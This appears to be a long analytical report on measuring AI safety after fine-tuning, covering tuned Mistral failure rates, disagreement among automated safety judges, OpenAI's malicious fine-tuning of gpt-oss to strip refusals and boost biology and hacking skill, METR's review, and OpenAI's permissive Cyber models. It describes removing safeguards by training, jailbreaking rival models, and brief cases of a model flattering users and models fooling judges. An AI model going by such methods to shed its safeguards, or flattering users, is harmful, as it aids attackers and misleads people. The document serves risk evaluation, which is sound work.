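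These are the failure rates for Mistral 7B, in per cent, where higher is worse:

| Category | Base | Tuned | Tuned on reworded data | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 9.1 | 68.7 | 6.3 | Resistance to jailbreaks and hidden or encoded instructions |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 16.7 | 58.9 | 12.6 | Resistance to reciting memorised text or leaking data |
| Data and model poisoning | 12.4 | 71.8 | 11.9 | Refusal to write malware or toxic text |
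| Improper output handling | 8.9 | 50.1 | 5.4 | Refusal of malicious requests and slurs |
| Excessive agency | 14.2 | 63.6 | 10.5 | Resistance to producing code-injection strings |
| Embedding weaknesses | 21.1 | 64.5 | 7.3 | Reasoning errors and breakdowns in output |
| Misinformation | 16.0 | 74.6 | 20.8 | Accuracy: false claims and invented software packages |

The requests for malware come closest to testing a dangerous capability, but ElZemity and colleagues don't report whether any of the resulting code worked. A higher failure rate in the "embedding weaknesses" category can even mean that a model is less capable, because the category includes puzzles about prime numbers and connected graphs, and a model that gets them wrong counts as vulnerable.

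Rewording the data brought failure rates below those of the base model in every category except misinformation. ElZemity and colleagues conclude that rewording preserves technical usefulness, but they report only failure rates and running times for the models tuned on the reworded data, not CyberMetric scores. The running times are weak evidence of usefulness, because the team explains that base models finish quickly by often refusing outright. The models tuned on the reworded data finished slightly faster still, which could mean that they refused even more.

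This gap matters because the remedy could have worked in different ways. If the reworded models learned as much about security as the others, then two versions of Mistral with the same knowledge failed 68.7% and 6.3% of the prompt injection tests, and the failure rate is almost useless as a measure of ability. If they learned less, some of the improvement in safety came from weaker training. A test of security skill on both versions would show which explanation is right.

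### The case for a definite training goal

Safety scores also fall when the training data has nothing to do with security. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded more often against Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B after the models were trained on school mathematics, judging the sentiment of film reviews, or ordinary code. The results for mathematics and film reviews are not evidence that the models became better at hacking.

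*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, by Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council (2026), examined how such results depend on researchers' choices. Anyone who fine-tunes a model must decide which layers to adjust, how many parameters to train and when to stop, and each decision can change the safety score. Two widely cited papers on preserving safety differ in all these settings, in their harmful questions and in the model that judges the replies, so their results are hard to compare.

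The Canadian team proposes that a safety study start from a definite goal. A company that fine-tunes a model for a task picks the settings that perform best on it, so the study should do the same and test the version a customer would use.

The team applied this to two Llama models and two Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It trained each model separately on five harmless datasets, four of which had answers that a program could check. The team used four combinations of settings and saved a version after each of five passes through the data, which produced 400 tuned models. It then gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts from four collections. Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to classify harmful content, judged whether each reply was harmful, and a second judge recorded whether the tuned model had complied.

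The table gives results for the most accurate version of each tuned model:

| Model and training task | Accuracy before and after | Replies judged harmful before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, advanced science questions | 48.1% → 74.1% | 5.1% → 3.6% |
| Llama 8B, school mathematics | 45.9% → 68.5% | 5.1% → 6.9% |
| Llama 1B, yes-or-no reading questions | 42.1% → 87.3% | 9.4% → 17.1% |
| Qwen 4B, school mathematics | 57.7% → 72.8% | 27.0% → 8.5% |
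| Qwen 4B, multiple-choice school science | 78.2% → 86.9% | 27.0% → 48.7% |
| Qwen 8B, multiple-choice school science | 86.4% → 91.0% | 6.8% → 35.8% |

Accuracy rose in every row, while the share of harmful replies rose in some and fell in others, so a change in the safety score is a poor guide to whether a model has gained ability. Safety generally worsened in the first two training passes and then recovered, so a researcher who stopped early would have reported more damage than a customer who trained for the best accuracy would see. The Kent models had not recovered after ten passes, but their training data included malicious requests with helpful answers, so the results don't conflict.

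The large rises for multiple-choice science were partly a measurement error. These models had learned to answer with a single letter, and they often did so even when asked for something harmful. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Similarly, when a Llama model trained on true-or-false questions was asked for a guide to destroying evidence of a murder, it replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard labelled this unsafe too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard mistook a lack of capability for a lack of safety.

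They recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text looks to another language model, alongside every safety score. Unusually high perplexity is a sign the replies may be gibberish. Researchers could also rewrite the safety prompts to match the format of the training task. A model tuned to answer multiple-choice questions would then have to choose between harmful and harmless options, which is closer to how people would use it.

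Even when replies were coherent, the safety results depended on the prompts and the judge. After training on mathematics, Llama 8B looked safer than its base model on the SORRY-Bench prompts but less safe on those from BeaverTails-Intent. For Llama 1B, the share of replies that Llama Guard classified as harmful fell during training, while the share that the other judge classified as compliant generally rose. Both trends can be correct, since a model may respond to a request without giving harmful help, but a paper that used only one judge would have missed one of them.

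The Canadian team tested a remedy, SafeLoRA, which limits how far fine-tuning can move a model's parameters away from its safety training. On the science questions, the safest version of Llama 1B cut harmful replies from 10.8% to 6.0%, but its accuracy fell from 55.4% to 46.3%. The Kent study gives no such accuracy figures for its reworded models. None of the Canadian team's tasks was hazardous, so its accuracy figures don't measure dangerous capability either. A study of security models would need a goal such as solving a set number of practical hacking exercises.

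### A "cyber" score that rewards refusals

A benchmark can use prompts about hacking and still measure nothing but willingness. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited publicly available fine-tuned models at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology. They grouped 15 benchmarks under four headings, one of which is Cyber. At one point they describe this heading as "offensive cyber capabilities", but they calculate the score for each benchmark as follows:

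Cyber score = 100 × (1 − share of unsafe replies)

A model that refuses everything would score 100, however good it was at hacking. For several of the benchmarks, including one on exploiting vulnerabilities, the judge sees only the model's reply and labels it "refusal" or "accept", so a working exploit and a hopeless attempt both count as "accept".

The Cyber scores make more sense as a measure of whether a model had learned to refuse than as a measure of its hacking skill. Llama 3.2 1B scored about 26.5 before Meta trained it to follow instructions and 61.0 afterwards. The raw model also did worse on general knowledge and reasoning, so its lower Cyber score is unlikely to mean that it was the better hacker.

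CyberXP Agent, a specialist derived from the same model, shows the opposite pattern. Its maker tuned it on a cybersecurity dataset to assess threats, and its Cyber score was about 77, well above the instruction-trained model's 61.0. This doesn't rule out dangerous capabilities, because the model could have learned a great deal about security and still scored higher if it refused more of the hostile requests.

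Han and Takahashi also built a patch that strengthens refusals by adjusting a model's parameters directly, without further training. The harshest version raised the average Cyber score of four tuned Qwen models from 60.1 to 86.8, but it also raised their refusal rate on harmless requests that looked suspicious from about 74% to about 95% and cut their general ability score from 22.0 to 9.2. Han and Takahashi prefer a milder version and warn against judging a patch by its safety and cyber scores alone. Their score suits their purpose of finding out whether a model will help with misuse, but to test capability gain, the judge would also have to record whether the help worked.

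### How far to trust an automated judge

Even a score for willingness depends on recognising refusals, and Han and Takahashi's three judges, all language models, often labelled the same reply differently. Each judge gave one of two labels to nearly 276,000 replies. All three labels matched for only 22.4% of the replies, less than the 25% expected if each label had been chosen by coin toss.

Replies to cyber questions were especially difficult to classify. Han and Takahashi asked a fourth model to check samples of the majority verdicts. It agreed with 95.4% of the sampled verdicts on a general knowledge test and 79.2% on a general test of harmful requests, but only 52.5% on one of the cyber benchmarks. Some replies that the majority had labelled refusals began with what looked like instructions for an attack.

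Disagreement between judges on this scale can reverse a conclusion. By majority vote, the milder patch raised the average safety score of the tuned Llama 1B models by 8.5 points. With Qwen as the only judge, the score rose by 12.1 points, but with either Llama or Gemma as the only judge, it fell by 0.1 points.

Other studies suggest problems beyond the choice of judge. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their priors. If that holds in computer security, telling a judge that the user is an authorised tester may not stop it from marking a legitimate exploit unsafe. Researchers can't simply correct for a judge's strictness, because *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found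 that judges' disagreements vary with the type of harm and the criterion. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also describes earlier work in which models fooled judges with replies that sounded harmful but would not help an attacker, which lowers the models' safety scores.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. Of 300 replies from fine-tuned models, people judged 136 unsafe and GPT-4o judged 150 unsafe. On a separate set of about 3,150 replies, GPT-4o labelled 417 unsafe and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 478. Similar totals can hide disagreements about individual replies, but they suggest that a capable judge can reasonably estimate the overall rate of unsafe replies to ordinary harmful requests. The Kent team's use of GPT-4o is therefore less worrying than using a smaller judge would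 be. A few percentage points of judging error also could not explain a drop from 0.95 to 0.15, unless the tuned models' replies had become incoherent, which the first Kent study does not report checking.

### From a lower score to a more dangerous model

A lower safety score after fine-tuning means that attackers can do more with a model only if the model now complies with harmful requests it used to refuse, is able to carry them out, and previously kept that ability out of attackers' reach by refusing. All three conditions could easily hold for a powerful commercial model that only its developer can modify.

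The inference is much weaker for the Kent models. Their safety scores combine refusals with susceptibility to tricks, factual errors and runaway output, so a fall could reflect changes in any of these. Nobody tested whether the models could complete an attack, and anyone with modest skill could already remove the base models' refusals. ElZemity and colleagues address this last point in their threat model, arguing that a skilled person could tune a model and put it online, where inexperienced criminals could use it without training anything. Lost refusals could do harm this way, but how much still depends on how useful the model's help is, and far stronger open-weight models are now available.

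A higher safety score also doesn't show that a model is harmless. The models tuned on reworded data may have kept their skill and learned refusals that another short round of fine-tuning would remove.

The missing measurement is how much tuning improves a model's performance on practical security tasks. The Kent researchers would also need to test the models they trained on the reworded data. If those models solved as many tasks as the original tuned ones, the rewording changed the models' behaviour without reducing their skill. If neither version beat the base model, the gains on CyberMetric reflected textbook knowledge or better formatting, and the safety scores fell without any gain in skill at those tasks.

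Testers have to remove refusals before they can measure capability gain, and this is difficult to do cleanly. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) compares security agents with and without refusals and warns that "uncensored" versions of a model are imperfect comparisons, because the editing may change more than refusals. Testers can check for this by running both versions on harmless tasks, where their scores should match. They can also choose practice-system exercises that the base model already agrees to attempt, and count any remaining refusals separately from failures.

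Another problem is that small models might solve none of the tasks before or after tuning. Scores of zero both times would show that neither model is a capable attacker, but could miss progress towards becoming one. The tests should therefore include easy tasks or give credit for intermediate steps, such as finding the flaw before exploiting it.

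## gpt-oss: fine-tuning for the worst case before release

OpenAI made this kind of comparison in 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. A team at the company trained the larger model to stop refusing requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss that August.

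### Why refusal tests were not enough

Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the models refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues object that these tests cover only the released version, and a determined attacker will fine-tune the model first. "Uncensored" versions of many open models were already online. Developers had usually ignored malicious fine-tuning, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*.

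A company that misjudges a closed model can correct the mistake. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI reverted to an earlier version in 2025 after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Nobody can withdraw gpt-oss-120b like this, and people were downloading it more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company cannot add safeguards to copies already in circulation or cut off an attacker's access. Testing can therefore keep the model away from attackers only if it happens before release.

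OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to the High capability level in biology or computer security, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biology capabilities of open-weight models. It did not fine-tune specifically for AI self-improvement, the remaining category in its policy, because gpt-oss was far from High in that category and seemed unlikely to reach that level with a little extra training.

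### Three dangerous versions

Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who has technical expertise, a good system for reinforcement learning, access to specialised data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The attacker could therefore spend about as much on tuning the model as OpenAI's final training run would have cost, so they mainly lack the expertise to build their own.

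To make the helpful-only version, the team ran a further round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly zero. The model still did well on general science questions, a sign that the training had not damaged its other abilities.

For the biology version, OpenAI combined this training with practice at web browsing and material on biology, some of it from specialists. OpenAI had found that browsing substantially raised earlier models' scores on its biology tests. It also added practice at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill at which the model was still furthest behind human experts after early experiments.

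For the cyber version, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag exercises in an isolated environment with ordinary security tools. It reserved the professional-level exercises for the final test. The model also had a web browser, which it could have used to look up published solutions. To prevent this, the team blocked sites that carried solutions, any page containing the hidden token and, in most cases, any page naming the exercise. The team saw no cheating through the browser.

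OpenAI didn't release any of these versions. It compared them with o3, a closed model it already sold, and on biology also with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

### Biology scores

OpenAI used four biology tests of its own. The first consists of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and another model marks the answers against an expert rubric. The second is a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working in a field. In ProtocolQA, the model reads about a failed experiment and has to identify what was wrong with the published protocol. TroubleshootingBench is similar but uses protocols that scientists had used themselves and that are not online. Only the long questions drew many refusals from the original model.

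Wallace and colleagues show the scores in bar charts. The figures below, all percentages, come from Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an online summary of the paper that appears to have taken them from those charts. The expert baselines are OpenAI's.

| Version | Long questions | Tacit knowledge | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss | 0.0 | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
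| Helpful-only | 62.5 | 67.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Helpful-only with browsing | 66.9 | 75.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Biology version | 71.5 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3, helpful-only with browsing | 72.0 | 76.9 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 74.4 | 68.7 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 66.6 | 74.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 76.8 | 67.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Human experts | about 20 | 63 or 80 | 54 | 36.4 |

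On the long questions, most of the apparent gain came from removing refusals. The original model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the helpful-only version scored 62.5. Browsing then added 4.4 points and the biological training another 4.6. About 87% of the final score reflects ability the original model already had. On the other three tests, all the tuning together added only 7.7, 1.7 and 2.7 points, and nearly all of the 7.7 came with browsing.

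The sources disagree about whether the biology version beat o3 on tacit knowledge. Wallace and colleagues put it one point ahead, OpenAI's model card lists o3 as the best performer, and Papernotes' figures put o3 1.2 points ahead. A gap of about one point is probably noise. o3 had a clear lead on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, which test whether a model can work out why an experiment failed.

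SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, supplied four more tests. They cover virology troubleshooting, work with human pathogens, molecular biology methods, and "world-class" questions that only a few specialists could answer. Papernotes gives these scores, again in per cent:

| Version | Virology | Human pathogens | Molecular biology | World-class biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 42.2 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 42.0 |
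| Helpful-only with browsing | 38.2 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 49.6 |
| Biology version | 36.4 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 47.9 |
| o3, helpful-only with browsing | not given | 49.0 | 47.5 | 54.8 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 26.7 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 44.8 | 50.6 | 44.3 | 43.1 |

Wallace and colleagues used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product, to estimate how well DeepSeek R1 would do with browsing. They say their tuned models beat the product by about 3 to 5 points on average. In these figures, the biology version leads by that much on three of the tests but trails by 8.4 points on virology, which cuts its average lead to about one point.

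The most heavily trained version is not always the most capable. In the virology column, the helpful-only version scored 5.8 points higher than the biology version. With 101 questions, the difference may be chance. But a real attacker could keep several versions and use whichever worked best for the task, so a worst-case estimate should take the best score in each column.

### Hacking scores

The cyber version gained much less. OpenAI counted an exercise as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 tries.

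| Test | Original gpt-oss | Cyber version | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level exercises | Second to o3 | Not reported, because it trained on them | Best |
| Professional exercises | Slightly below the cyber version, within the margin of error | 3 points below o3 | Best |
| Simulated networks, without hints | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The simulated networks test whether a model can carry out a whole operation, such as breaking into one machine and using it to reach another. OpenAI used five, four easy and one of medium difficulty, and expected a security professional to solve them all. The paper and the model card differ on whether any model succeeded with hints, but no model succeeded without hints.

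Removing refusals made no difference here because the original gpt-oss never refused these tasks. Browsing hardly helped either. The cyber version didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, or gave up on promising approaches and guessed, and had little to do with security knowledge. More security exercises were unlikely to fix these problems, but a better general model might avoid them.

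The team also tried training on successful solutions from another model and having gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four points.

An attacker could simply try more often. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many tries gpt-oss would need by fitting this formula to its results:

Share solved after k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on a single try, and α reflects how much each new try differs from the last. If tries were independent, α would be 1. It is lower when the model tends to fail in the same way again. In an invented example where p is 20%, independent tries would reach a 75% success rate by the seventh try, but with an α of 0.31 it would take about 360.

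For gpt-oss, the team estimated that solving 75% of the professional exercises would take 367 tries. A well-funded group could afford that many while searching open-source code for flaws on its own computers, but an intruder on a live network would risk detection long before the last one.

### The case for release

OpenAI assumes that its fine-tuned models show roughly the most an attacker could get out of gpt-oss. Those models did no better overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, so it concludes that gpt-oss would stay below High even if an attacker fine-tuned it. It also argues that the release would add little risk because other open-weight models were nearly as good at biology.

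The comparison with o3 is less clear-cut than it appears in the paper's abstract. The biology version was well behind o3 at troubleshooting experiments but about level with it on SecureBio's tests, where it led on two of the three for which both have scores. SecureBio also ran longer design tasks and had people probe the models by hand, and it judged the tuned gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3. In hacking, the 3-point gap is small for a test whose margins of error span several points, and the results are described as "comparable" in the model card.

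If the tuned models were roughly as capable as o3, how far they fell below High depends on how far o3 did. In hacking, o3 seems to have been well below High, since it could not break into even the easy simulated networks unaided. The gap was smaller in biology. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, described o3 as close to the threshold and reported that it had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, falling short only on ProtocolQA. OpenAI had treated another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in July 2025, a few weeks before it released gpt-oss.

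That count depends on which expert score the model has to beat. On tacit knowledge, a strong individual expert scored 63%, while the experts' most common answers scored 80%. Both o3 and the biology version scored between the two. The tests are also indirect evidence, because High capability in biology concerns how much a model helps novices, and no novices took part.

### How small was the added risk?

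OpenAI's comparison with other open-weight models was uneven, mostly in ways that made gpt-oss look more dangerous. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm and gave it a browser. It used jailbreaks to get around refusals from DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, but it didn't maliciously fine-tune them or, in its own tests, let them browse. Training those models in the same way would probably have raised their scores and made gpt-oss look less unusual. When none of the models had browsing, the helpful-only version of gpt-oss led the other open models only on TroubleshootingBench.

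That exception matters somewhat, because the models were furthest from expert level in practical troubleshooting. The biology version scored 7.3 points higher than the best of the other open models, and Wallace and colleagues call the lead statistically significant. But OpenAI scored the models on only 52 questions, so the lead amounts to fewer than four questions. The significance may come largely from repeated attempts at the same questions, which are weak evidence of how the models would compare on new ones.

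For hacking, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3. The marginal-risk argument therefore covers only biology. The case for releasing a model that anyone could train to hack rested on the model's low absolute hacking ability.

The open-weight baseline also improved while OpenAI was testing. At first the company compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through, too late for SecureBio's tests, and OpenAI relied on them to conclude that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. The same model would have looked like a larger step a few weeks earlier. Once released, gpt-oss became part of the baseline for the next developer. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of small steps could take open models to High or Critical, and they recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

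Neither measure is enough to decide whether a release is worthwhile, because that also depends on the benefits. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that open models at roughly this level of capability would lead to deaths. Its author would not campaign for their release, but thinks people concerned with larger catastrophes should not campaign against it either. The author expects releasing more capable models to do more harm than good.

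### Was this really the worst case?

Wallace described the aim as estimating a rough "upper bound" on the harm attackers could do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI launches red teaming*. Yet the model card warns that the hacking scores are probably lower bounds on ability, because better tools or elicitation could raise them. Both descriptions make sense if the upper bound is a judgement about attackers. The scores measure only what OpenAI's team achieved, but that team tried harder than most attackers could, so most attackers should do no better.

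The team probably got further than most attackers would, because it used OpenAI's own system for training reasoning models and because some of the biology data took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have. To test whether extra computing power would help in biology, the team also had many copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer, but this brought no improvement.

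The training data was a weaker point, and Wallace and colleagues describe it as fairly small and incomplete. The 264 security exercises covered cryptography well, for example, but the data included no real zero-days. The team also used simple tools, although other researchers had improved results by dividing the work among several agents. Many of the cyber version's failures came from poor planning and time management, so organising the work better might have helped more than further training.

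An attacker might also try to supply biological knowledge that gpt-oss lacked. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the original training data and cut several other biology datasets by about half. To test whether the cut mattered, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without that cut. After the same anti-refusal training, both did about equally well in biology. Wallace and colleagues conclude that attackers may find no quick gains in adding biology data. But the comparison was not designed to test the effect of the filter, and they list the filtered material among the things their worst-case estimate left out.

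Other researchers have had more success with filtering. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology, and suggest that the results depend on how developers filter. They add that precise comparisons are difficult because developers often don't report in their model cards how much data they removed.

### What METR reviewed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and test transcripts. The draft's preliminary results and the transcripts came from a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini rather than gpt-oss. The reviewers then questioned OpenAI's researchers in a meeting. This early review let METR suggest changes before OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments.

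OpenAI limited the suggestions it would consider. They had to concern elicitation or additional tests, bear on catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. It asked OpenAI to:

- check that its ProtocolQA results were robust
- train the model on material more like ProtocolQA
- show how scores changed with more computing power at the time of the test
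- state what resources it assumed an attacker would have
- separate failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability
- publish and justify clear criteria for classifying a model as High

ProtocolQA received so much attention because it was the only test on which o3 had not passed the expert baseline. If OpenAI had underestimated gpt-oss on this test, it might have missed the result that mattered most to a High classification. OpenAI therefore added the practice at finding protocol errors and built TroubleshootingBench, whose answers the model could not have seen online. It also fixed a fault in an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had inflated models' scores, and retested all the models.

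METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the other, which concerned criteria. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High in biology, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what score would have led OpenAI to call the fine-tuned gpt-oss High, though they can check that it scored below o3 on most of OpenAI's tests.

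OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from the three reviewers and said it had acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 most urgent. It declined a proposal to drop ProtocolQA for covering real troubleshooting poorly, replying that no other test gave the same information. METR understood that OpenAI had adopted 9 of METR's own 17 recommendations, but METR's summary table lists 8 as adopted.

METR did not assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI asked it to judge whether the justifications for the thresholds were clear and whether OpenAI had elicited the evidence properly, but not whether the justifications were valid. The review also left out actors with more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined. METR's example is a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate work and then publishes the result for others to build on. Such a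 company might make gpt-oss more dangerous without intending harm.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its published account. METR says its conclusions did not change, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the early draft and the published paper. The reference was in its discussion of the High criteria, about which METR still had concerns.

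### After gpt-oss

Malicious fine-tuning has not become a settled part of releasing an open-weight model. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues listed tests of tampered models among the field's open technical problems. Outside researchers have applied similar methods to other models. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of many sizes and measured their dangerous capabilities in biochemistry and hacking. The gap in these capabilities between the safeguarded and modified versions grew with model size, so refusal tests miss more of what a modified model can do as models become stronger.

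Fine-tuning can also test whether a developer's data filtering worked. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a study of models such as Evo 2, which learn from DNA sequences instead of text. Developers had tried to keep data on dangerous pathogens out of training, but the researchers found that harmful knowledge could persist and that common techniques could recover it. Studies of models that are already public can warn defenders and later developers, but they come too late to prevent the models' release. Government testers have since examined much stronger open-weight models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

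The 2025 scores are now out of date. In April 2026, SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that they exceeded every expert score on its tests of biological knowledge. Finding that a model was no better than o3 was informative in August 2025 because o3 was still near the frontier, but that comparison is little help in judging the risk of releasing a model in late 2026.

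Open models were also likely to reach the level that OpenAI had ruled out for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the best closed models by 6 to 12 months. With that lag, open models would have caught up between January and July 2026 with ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI treated as High in biology.

A High result would be much harder to act on for an open-weight model than for a closed one. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove them. Wallace and colleagues suggest both investing in society's defences against biological and cyber attacks and researching models that resist harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues doubt that resistance can ever be complete, because they think an attacker with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards. In their view, developers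 can only hope to make this take more effort.

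## OpenAI's cybersecurity models, from GPT-5.4-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

When OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, it gave up control over who could use the model and for what. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can leave the safeguards on the version it sells to everyone and offer a less restricted specialist version to customers it has checked. OpenAI did this with four cybersecurity models in 2026. The early ones differed mainly in refusing less. Later ones were also more skilled, but much of the added skill came from newer base models rather than from specialist training.

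### More permission, little new ability

OpenAI needed a more permissive model partly because of its own capability thresholds. GPT-5.4 Thinking, released on March 5, was its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Such safeguards obstruct defenders as well as attackers, because both may ask for proof that a flaw is exploitable. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

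GPT-5.4-Cyber came out that spring. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity* describes a model that refused legitimate security work less often and added binary reverse engineering, the analysis of compiled software without its source code. The lower refusal rate is a change in what the model is permitted to do. The reverse engineering could be a change in either permission or ability, since GPT-5.4 may have been unable to do it or may have been able to but refused.

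OpenAI was more explicit about GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it previewed on May 7 for defenders of critical infrastructure. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the model as "primarily trained to be more permissive on security-related tasks". OpenAI did not intend to increase the model's ability significantly and did not expect the preview to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber evaluation.

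OpenAI illustrated the difference by comparing responses to the same task at three levels of access. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write a demonstration exploit for a published flaw and offered defensive help instead, such as a scanner for affected versions. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's scheme for vetted defenders, wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to do both. The first two responses came from the same model, so only the permissions differed.

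The user's request to attack the live target included no evidence that the user owned the target. That would have been a good reason to refuse if requests were judged only by their content. OpenAI had instead moved that judgement to its process for approving customers.

### The June update

In June, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it described as more capable and more permissive. About 30 partner organisations had access, according to CyberMaterial. The new version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, against 81.8% for the model OpenAI compared it with. On ExploitGym, where a model must turn a known flaw into a working exploit, the score rose from 25.95% to 39.5%.

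The update helped more on ExploitGym, which comes closer to a real attack, than on CyberGym. The updated model solved about 50% more tasks on ExploitGym and failed about a fifth fewer on CyberGym. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* also reports a rise from 63.1% to 69.8% on a third test, SEC-bench Pro.

These gains are hard to interpret because the two outlets disagree about which model was the baseline. Machine Heart attributes the lower scores to GPT-5.5, the general model, while CyberMaterial attributes them to the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. One outlet probably mislabelled the baseline, since two different models are unlikely to both score exactly 81.8% on one test and 25.95% on another.

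If the baseline was GPT-5.5, some of the improvement may have come from removing refusals. If it was the preview, more of the improvement was probably new ability, because OpenAI had already removed many of those refusals. Refusals could still have affected that comparison, since GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of a set of higher-risk requests when OpenAI tested it in August.

### GPT-5.6-Cyber: almost no refusals, mixed gains in skill

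OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is built on GPT-5.6 Sol, on August 10. It trained the model to refuse less and to perform better at specialised work, such as finding unknown flaws. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports separate tests of refusals and ability.

To test permission, OpenAI measured how often models completed requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting around a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests. Sol completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2.0% when OpenAI switched off its automatic request filters for approved defenders. The filters made almost no difference because Sol's own training led it to refuse nearly all the requests, so OpenAI had to train a different model to change the result.

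The completion rate measures only willingness, since OpenAI describes no check that the responses worked. The tests of ability gave a much less one-sided picture:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6-Cyber compared with Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into a working exploit | Better |
| Internal test of unknown flaws | Find serious flaws in current open-source software and rate their severity | Better |
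| Internal test of discovery and reporting | Find flaws in software with at least one known flaw and write a report | Worse |
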